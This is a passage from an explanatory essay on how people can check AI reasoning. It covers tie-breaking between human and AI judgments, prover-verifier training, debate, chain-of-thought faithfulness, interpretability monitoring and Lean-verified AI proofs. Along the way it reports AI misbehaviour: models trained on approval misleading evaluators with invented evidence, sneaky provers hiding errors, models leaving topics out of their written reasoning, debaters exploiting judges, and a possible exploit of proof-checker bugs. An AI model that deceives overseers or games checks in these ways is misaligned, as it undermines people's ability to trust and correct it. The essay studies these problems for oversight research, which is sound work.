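These results count against the idea that people follow the most forceful text. The extreme explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off, and participants took much longer to answer after reading them. But the neutral explanations were also fluent, so any competent-sounding reason may be enough to persuade people. If so, training that rewards convincing output could make people rely on AI more often when they should not, even if the text does not sound like an advertisement. However, neither experiment separated the effects of fluency and content.

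### Judging separately and breaking ties

In interviews after the MIT Solve experiment, several screeners asked to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) go further and never show people the AI's answer. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

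Suppose the AI is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, each person is right in 70%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the first person and the AI are both right 560 times and both wrong 60 times. They disagree in the remaining 380 cases, where a second person breaks the tie and gets 266 right. The total is 826 correct answers, compared with 800 for the AI alone and 700 for a person alone.

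Now suppose the first person sees the AI's answer as advice. Berger and colleagues pooled data from ten sets of human judgments and found that when people disagreed with the AI and it was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their answer 80% of the time. At those rates, the advised person gets about 754 of the 1,000 cases right, losing more by keeping their own wrong answers than they gain by rejecting the AI's wrong answers.

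The example overstates how well the tie-breaker does, because people and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard. In the pooled data, tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. At these rates, the total falls from 826 to about 796, just below the total for the AI alone but well above that for the advised person.

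Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure using data from existing experiments. They combined people's unaided answers in every possible pair and compared the results with the answers of people who had received AI advice. Tie-breaking was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Four of the datasets also included people who saw explanations, in 16 conditions. Tie-breaking did better in 11 of these, about as well in two and worse in three.

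The 11 wins are less impressive on inspection. In three of them, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake saw highlighted words, a heat map or example reviews but not the AI's answer, so they had no recommendation to follow. In seven others, online workers classified beer and book reviews, and the intervals all include zero.

The remaining win, which is the most relevant here, comes from Chanda and colleagues' melanoma experiment, in which explanations raised 116 dermatologists' trust but not their accuracy. Tie-breaking beat explained advice by about three points (interval 0.5 to 4.7). This is decent evidence, though from only one experiment, that skilled doctors can contribute more by judging independently than by evaluating the AI's reasons.

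Some of the gain also comes from consulting more people. Tie-breaking needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while the comparison group had only one person per case. A fairer test would let a second person review difficult cases under both procedures. In a real clinic, the tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed, which could change how she judges it.

Tie-breaking is worse than advice at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, tie-breaking produced the right final answer about 12 percentage points less often than advised people did, and when the AI was right, it did so about 10 points more often. Tie-breaking was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital that worries most about rare but serious AI errors might reasonably prefer advice.

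All three losses came from the hotel reviews, in conditions where people could see the AI's answer. People alone spotted fake reviews 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so a human tie-breaker did little better than chance. The largest loss, six points, was to people who saw the AI's answer and were told how accurate it was.

The arithmetic shows when the AI is too strong for this procedure. If the AI is right with probability *p*, each person is right with probability *h*, and errors are independent, its accuracy is

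*hp* + *h*²(1 − *p*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*p*.

This exceeds *p* only if

(*h* / (1 − *h*))² > *p* / (1 − *p*).

People who are right 70% of the time can therefore improve on an AI that is right up to about 84% of the time, but they make a better one less accurate. Tie-breaking would have made the ear doctors about 85% accurate, less than the 90% they reached by looking at their network's labels. With professors in both human roles, it would have reached about 94%, more than the 90% they reached with the labels but less than the network alone. The choice of tie-breaker matters a great deal, and Berger and colleagues suggest giving the role to senior staff, who would see only a minority of cases.

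MIT Solve already has two people screen each proposal independently and discuss it if they disagree. If an AI replaced one of them, the other would disagree with it on about 46% of proposals, judging by the unaided screeners. If a second person screened only those proposals, each proposal would need an average of about one and a half human screeners instead of two. Nobody knows which proposals deserved to pass, which makes the rationales hard to judge and also leaves it unknown whether the selection would improve. But at least one person who had not read the AI's rationale would support every decision and could give the applicant their own reasons.

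## Models trained to give reasons a weaker judge can check

GPT-4's rationales made MIT Solve's screeners more willing to reject proposals but gave them little they could check. A developer can instead train a model to give reasons that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They wanted to improve legibility, which is how easily a reader with limited time or skill can check an output and judge it correctly.

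Having people check every solution during training would be slow and expensive, so the researchers used a much weaker language model instead. They then tested whether this training also made the solutions easier for people to check. If it does, the method might still help when AI systems are far more capable than the people overseeing them.

### The prover-verifier game

The game has two players, both language models from the GPT-4 family. The prover writes a step-by-step solution to a problem, and the verifier scores how likely the solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

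The prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. Training rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions:

- completeness: the helpful prover always writes a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it;
- soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

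They proved that the stable outcomes of an idealized game are exactly those that meet both conditions. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, so the result is not guaranteed to hold for real neural networks. In practice, they looked for a prover that was usually right and a verifier that was hard to fool.

The reward that worked best compares the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for one attempt minus the average score for those attempts. If *V*′ is zero or less, the reward is −1. If *V*′ is positive, the reward is *V*′ when the solution fits the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and −*V*′ when it doesn't. A correct solution that scores 0.5 above average therefore gets a reward of 0.5 in the helpful role and −0.5 in the sneaky role.

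Training runs in rounds, and both models return to their original state at the start of each one. The verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier. Only the verifier's mix of training solutions changes between rounds. Solutions from the newest prover replace some of the older ones, so the verifier now trains on incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly in the previous round.

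The problems were grade-school math questions with known numerical answers. In one, two friends must paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost of the paint. Each gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. A sneaky solution from a late round lays out the steps properly but divides 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875. Rounding up then gives four gallons instead of three, so each friend pays $100 instead of $75. Sneaky solutions from early rounds were often full of obvious mistakes.

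### What happened to accuracy and to checking

To test legibility, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgments. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training.

For comparison, the researchers trained the prover only to get the right answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones.

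With checkability training, the helpful prover grew more accurate from round to round, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they could check its solutions as well as those of the original model. But its accuracy rose only half as much as that of the prover trained for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two provers' accuracies at 60% and 80%, which would mean the original model was right about 40% of the time.

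| Training | Model's accuracy | How well people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Before either training | about 40% (implied) | Well |
| Correctness only | 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Checkability | 60% | As well as before training |

Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax." Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much harm errors do. Suppose a user accepts every answer from the model trained for correctness. In 100 problems, she gets 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Now suppose she checks the more legible model's answers instead, and accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. She gets 57 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 35 problems with no answer. She avoids 12 errors but loses 23 right answers, so she comes out ahead only if an error does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. She does better if she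 can solve the rejected problems herself, but then she needs the AI less.

The contractors may have struggled with the solutions trained for correctness partly because those solutions were long, and 45 seconds is not much time to read several versions of a calculation. The scoring may also have been slightly unfair. The contractors had to judge the whole solution, but the researchers defined correctness by the final answer. If the researchers scored the contractors the same way, they would have marked a contractor wrong for noticing a mistake in a solution that still reached the right number.

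### Finding the answer and explaining it with different models

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their prover lost more accuracy than necessary because it had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee split these jobs between two models. The solver is trained only for correctness. The translator rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers, as in the original game.

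The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translator's versions on 56.9%, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. A prover trained in the ordinary game was right on only 22.3%, but Kim and Lee note that it had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may partly explain its low score.

They did not test the translations on people. They observed that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but that isn't evidence that readers would catch more errors. They call the translator "faithful," meaning only that it keeps the solver's answer. The translator's solution could reach that answer by a completely different route, in which case it would not show how the solver produced it.

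*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) used another AI, rather than people, to score a model's legibility. Training the model to make real use of its written reasoning raised the score by 1.5 points, while training only for correctness lowered it by 2.1. The direction agrees with OpenAI's result, but the changes are small.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the beginnings of solutions written by 12 stronger models and measured how often the small models could finish the problem. Across about 84,000 solutions, reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help less, though the correlation between the accuracy and helpfulness rankings was only about −0.17. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th in helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking,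 which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first. Strong models can evidently write reasoning that weaker ones can use. However, the measure included only correct solutions, so it doesn't show whether a weaker model would notice an incorrect one.

### Training on human approval

Developers more often train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model trains to earn high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to spot wrong answers.

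The study had two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per question. In the other, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

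The table shows how often the evaluators accepted wrong answers before and after the training. The researchers tried two kinds of approval signal for the reading questions.

| Task and source of the approval signal | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
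| Programming, simulated evaluators | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved. With the signal based on ratings of similar arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, up from 42.9% before and worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The evaluators had not become careless, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Although nobody had told the model to mislead anyone, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and supported by more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its faulty programs were also harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests.

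This is a clear case of apparent acceptance produced by the training itself. The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators worked under time limits, so the effect may differ in size in current systems. But the same incentive arises whenever developers reward a model for answers that people approve of without checking thoroughly.

Prover-verifier training also rewards a model for convincing a limited judge, the verifier, but here the reward also depends on whether the answer is correct, and the verifier keeps learning from the tricks that fooled it. To test how much the reward for correctness matters, Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded convincingness alone while still updating the verifier. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people became no better at judging the solutions. That comparison came from a flawed pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in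 order over a month and may have been affected by practice or fatigue.

Wen and colleagues found that a model trained for correctness alone misled people far less often than one trained for approval, but the OpenAI study found that such training made solutions harder to check. Both results make sense if training for correctness doesn't reward a model for persuading readers or for being clear to them.

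### Debate before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, because a judge who can't find the flaw in an argument might recognize it once someone points it out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 507 people without expertise in the subjects debated.

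The debates concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of up to 100 words, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each participant chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, true or false, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

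The improvement looks larger than it is because the debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, too few to reliably distinguish its final score of 57.6% from 50%. The comparison group, apparently 80 people, started ten points above the debate group and ended nine points below it, and that final gap could also be chance. The debates probably corrected some false beliefs, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

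Carro and colleagues also tested whether people did better on a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the *p*-value was 1.0, so this is no real evidence that what people learned from the debate carried over. Combining several people's judgments by weighted voting raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges that were weaker than the debaters mostly gained little. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. These models already knew far more about the topics than the human judges did, so they had less to learn from a debate, and it could talk them out of more correct answers.

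Earlier experiments, which Carro and colleagues review, had similarly mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. In one case, accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In another, models trained through debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback.

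Oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between an AI and its overseer widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate worked best for a given gap, but all four methods succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

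The experiments so far test whether a reader can tell if an answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately set aside how the model reached it. This is reasonable in mathematics, because a valid solution proves its answer however the model found it. A written case for a diagnosis proves much less, since it can leave out evidence against the diagnosis. Doctors therefore have more reason to care whether a chain-of-thought explanation faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

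A model's written reasoning often omits something that influenced its answer. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favors answer B. Models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested individual steps by restarting small reasoning models 50 times from each point in a solution and measuring how often they reached their original answer. One geometry solution contained two steps that look much alike on the page. In the first, the model wrote that it might have misread the problem, and the chance of reaching its original answer did not change. In the second, it wrote that it might have misplaced one point, and that chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

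AI judges that read the solutions identified the steps that mattered better than a simple baseline did, but much worse than was possible in principle. A judge trained for the task did fairly well on solutions with wrong final answers and poorly on those with right ones. Du and colleagues did not test people, but a person without the restarts would have only the same text to judge from.

They also found that a model allowed to think at length was already likely to answer correctly from the first step in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% for the same model without long thinking. They conclude that the problems were "effectively solved before the response begins," which may go too far because the restarted models also wrote out their reasoning. The models may still have needed to reason in writing, even if they didn't need those particular words.

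The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to institute figures reported by Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model the institute had tested before could solve only problems that take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

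A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning can still write a clear solution that a reader may be able to check. But it is less safe to assume that this solution shows how the model reached its answer.

### Reading reasons from a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for a model's reasons inside the network, as others did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to fully explain how language models work by breaking them into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its focus to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*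 (2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Anthropic's J-lens tool reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. It averages, over many pieces of text, how small changes in one layer's activity affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activity into groups and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. This version recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

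Anthropic already uses translations of its models' internal activity to monitor them in production, but Lindsey cautions that the translations are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A translation could reveal a consideration that the model never wrote down, such as the hint about answer B, but it can't show that the answer is right. A doctor might learn that a diagnosis rested on the patient's age, but she would still have to judge whether age should have counted for so much. The translation could also be wrong, and she couldn't check it by examining the patient.

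### From weak models to people

OpenAI's method relies on people being able to check the solutions that a weak model can check. Only some of the experiments tested people, and none tested domain experts.

| Experiment | Who judged | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Small models and 75 hired contractors | School mathematics |
| Kim and Lee | Small models | School mathematics |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Small models | Mathematics, science and logic |
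| Wen and colleagues | 35 freelancers and 10 students | Reading questions and programs |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 lay people and several AI models | Debates on science and technology |
| Du and colleagues | AI models | Mainly mathematics |

The best evidence for the inference is that OpenAI's contractors had no part in the training and still became better at checking its results. But the training worked only with verifiers that had about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's compute. The prover wrote repetitive nonsense when the verifier was much smaller, and accurate but hard-to-read solutions when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have helped. If not, a developer would need to know which weak model resembles the intended reader, and there is no obvious way to choose one that stands in for a radiologist.

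Weak models and people also have different blind spots. One sneaky solution that the verifier scored highly states that November has 11 days when calculating the time from November 1 to February 28, an error almost any adult would notice. People get tired, run out of time and may be impressed by invented statistics. Carro and colleagues' results also show that the same debates can affect people and AI models differently, so it is risky to substitute one for the other.

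It is hard to predict how experts would fare. They know more than contractors, so they should catch more errors, and they might find a solution written for a weak model tediously detailed. But the tasks they care about often lack the self-contained steps of a school problem. The radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were no better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses than those given short answers. Nobody had trained GPT-4 to write reasoning that a weaker model could check, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with a model that had been.

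### Problems that no person can solve

OpenAI's contractors could have solved the problems themselves with more time. The 45-second limit was meant to simulate a gap in ability, which is quite different from a shortage of time. Another minute would let a rushed reader catch a wrong division she had missed, but even a week may not be enough for someone who has never learned the relevant mathematics.

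Checking may still work on harder problems because it is often much easier than solving, as with a route drawn through a maze. If a model can break a difficult argument into steps that are each easy to check, a person might verify an argument she could never have found. But a long argument may have thousands of steps, and some may depend on ideas the reader doesn't have. The falling success rates in the oversight games suggest that a bigger gap in ability makes checking harder, though they don't show that it becomes impossible.

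Training is another obstacle because the prover-verifier game requires correct answers, both to reward the prover and to teach the verifier. Developers usually don't have those answers for problems that nobody can solve. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would stay legible on others, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

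*Confirmation bias* (2025) calls this kind of difficulty a "dependency trap." People want AI to help where expert judgment is unreliable, but they need reliable judgment to confirm that the AI is helping. Researchers usually study this by having non-experts supervise an AI on questions that experts can answer. A good result would be encouraging, but it could only show that a method works up to the experts' level. To go further, researchers need questions that experts can't answer but that can be settled another way, such as by a program that checks formal proofs or by a later event. They could then give experts legible arguments for right and wrong answers and see how often the experts accept each.

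## Mathematicians and proofs they cannot read

A computer program can confirm that a proof is correct even if no person understands it, so mathematicians can test an AI's answer to a question that none of them could answer. In May 2026, mathematicians read a short proof by an OpenAI model, simplified it and explained why it works. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was too long for anyone to read. Within a day, other mathematicians were certain that the hypothesis was true, though nobody could yet explain why it was.

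### A disproof that people could read

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n*. Shrinking that grid to a fifth of its size raises the count to about 6*n*. Before shrinking, each point has 12 others at distance exactly 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and shrinking turns those distances into 1.

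On larger grids, Erdős could use distances that arise in more ways. His best arrangement had about *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n* pairs, where *C* is a constant. Because *C*/log log *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*.

Erdős conjectured that nobody could do substantially better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*¹⁺ᵟ once *n* is large enough. In *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had been testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems when the model refuted this conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many *n*, the model's arrangements have at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs.

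Outside mathematicians checked the proof before the announcement. Nine of them also published a shorter version of it, with their own comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

The construction builds on the algebra behind Erdős's grid. A grid point with coordinates *a* and *b* corresponds to the complex number *a* + *bi*. Some ordinary primes can be factored further using these numbers. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has absolute value 1, so adding it to any point moves that point exactly one unit. Every prime that factors in this way provides more such steps.

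The model replaced this number system with a sequence of larger ones, in which each number has *f* complex coordinates, and let *f* grow. Keeping just one coordinate of each number gives points in the plane. The proof shows that there are at most *A*ᶠ points and that each has, on average, at least *B*ᶠ others at distance 1. *A* and *B* do not depend on *f*, and *B* is greater than 1. Setting δ = log *B* / log *A* gives

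*B*ᶠ = (*A*ᶠ)ᵟ

so the average number of neighbors at distance 1 is at least the number of points raised to a fixed power. In the version by Alon and colleagues, δ is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive number refutes the conjecture. OpenAI reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

### What the mathematicians changed and learned

The model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the writing before the mathematicians received the proof. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he says he was soon convinced.

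Sawin made the main simplification. The model had used many different primes, each only once, and had to ensure there were enough of them without making the number systems too unwieldy. Sawin noticed that using one prime many times was enough, which removed the need to balance the two. The published example uses the prime 101. The mathematicians also traced the main ideas to earlier work on number fields. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, complains that the model's paper did not properly credit this work.

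Another of the nine, Victor Wang, thinks checking went smoothly because a complete argument fits in a few pages. He suspects the participants would have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer one.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, asked whether mathematicians had learned anything new about the problem from the proof, and answered with a "moderated yes." The proof showed that deep number theory bears on such geometric questions more than people suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

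Sawin's comments are better evidence of understanding than anyone's praise, because someone who knew only that the conjecture was false could not have written them. He explains why people would have missed the construction. The natural way to extend Erdős's idea is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points from it, but this gives Erdős's bound whichever system you pick, so there is no reason to expect that a sequence of ever larger systems would do better. Sawin also tried the new method on two related problems, including the unit distance problem in three dimensions, and identified what stops it from working in each.

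Several of the mathematicians think the proof was within human reach. Timothy Gowers imagined a list of hints that would lead an expert to it, starting with "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it," and guessed that the list would be fairly short. Wood believes the same group of experts would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had asked them a month earlier to look for one. These judgments were made with hindsight, and Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried and failed to build a counterexample, points out that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

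Wood also warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. The experiments in which models learned to mislead their evaluators support her concern. Computer-checked proofs offer some protection, because persuasive writing has no effect on a proof checker.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a complex number *s* whose real part exceeds 1, the function is the sum

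ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. The zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis implies that the count of primes up to any size stays very close to a known formula.

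On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and are used to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The release contained 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of code, but no paper explaining the argument.

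Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long and too unreadable to post. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also could not simply explain the proof himself. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

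The code is written in Lean, a programming language for stating definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step is tiny, such as concluding *B* from *A* and "if *A* then *B*." A proof contains so many of these steps that people leave the checking to software.

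A small program called the kernel decides whether Lean accepts a proof. An AI or a person can use any method to find the proof, but the kernel must accept every step. A formal proof is therefore a certificate in the sense used for the maze, since checking it only requires confirming that each step is allowed.

Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives this library as his main reason for using Lean. He also says AI now makes it practical for mathematicians to verify their own papers, which used to take far too much work for most of them.

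### The four checks

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Alpöge released his proof eight days later, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four questions about it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The communities first confirmed that the formal statement is the right one. Alpöge's main theorem uses Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted carefully.

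They then confirmed that the library compiles, meaning Lean can process all the code without errors. Dozens of people did this and obtained the same exported proof. Projects this large can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

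Third, they checked that the code proves that statement rather than one that looks like it. A huge library could contain an altered definition that makes a famous theorem trivial. Community members therefore wrote a separate file containing only the statement and relying only on Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's library proves, and both found an exact match.

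The last check tested whether the proof itself is valid. Lean's kernel could contain a bug, and Buzzard notes that it has had one that let false proofs through. An AI trained to get proofs accepted might find such a bug and exploit it. The communities therefore ran the exported proof through Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, some written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent.

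Sutherland (2026) describes these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. Older versions of two checkers could not process it because they did not support a construction it uses, but a newer version of one accepted it. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an extra assumption.

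Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran similar checks and describes them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Both men used Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of models that helped find the proof. That connection matters little because they published their methods and files, other people repeated the work, and the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can run on a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory.

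### The check that needs a human reader

Programs can do nearly all of the last three checks, but a person has to decide whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A program can compare two formal statements, as the tools in the third check did, but it can't compare a formal statement with an idea that nobody has formalized. If someone formalizes the idea, a person still has to judge whether that version is right.

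Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. He gives a two-line Lean version that compiles and looks right at first glance. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes this version false.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove would be more dangerous. Suppose someone stated the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros with a real part above 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so this version would be true and have an easy proof, which every checker would accept.

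Mathlib's actual statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one line long: for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. A number theorist can check this line in a minute, if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is right. That definition predates the proof, and nobody designed it to make the proof easier.

Alpöge's statements about Dirichlet *L*-functions need more care because he and Claude wrote them for this release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. They would be false without this restriction, because these functions also have zeros with real part exactly 0. A reader who doesn't know about those zeros can't tell that the restriction is needed, and might suspect that it leaves out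 difficult cases.

How much a person has to read depends on the theorem. Buzzard gives two much harder examples.

| Statement | What a person has to read beyond Mathlib | Has anyone checked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Nothing | Yes, experts in Lean and number theory |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions | Buzzard had met nobody who had carefully done so |
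| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines | Under review when Buzzard wrote |

An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the theorem's formal statement is correct is that the system proved it. This is sensible here, because a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false. However, a successful proof does not rule out errors that make a statement easier to prove.

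Lean code can also mislead people who never read the statement it proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 of the 290 cases he counts as having such code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. A reader who took the code as a guarantee of that theorem would have been wrong about 13% of the time. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more.

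OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. By itself, this is only weak evidence that Lean code prevents such errors, because even if retractions had nothing to do with Lean, there would be about a one in six chance that all three papers lacked code.

### When the checked proof is not the written one

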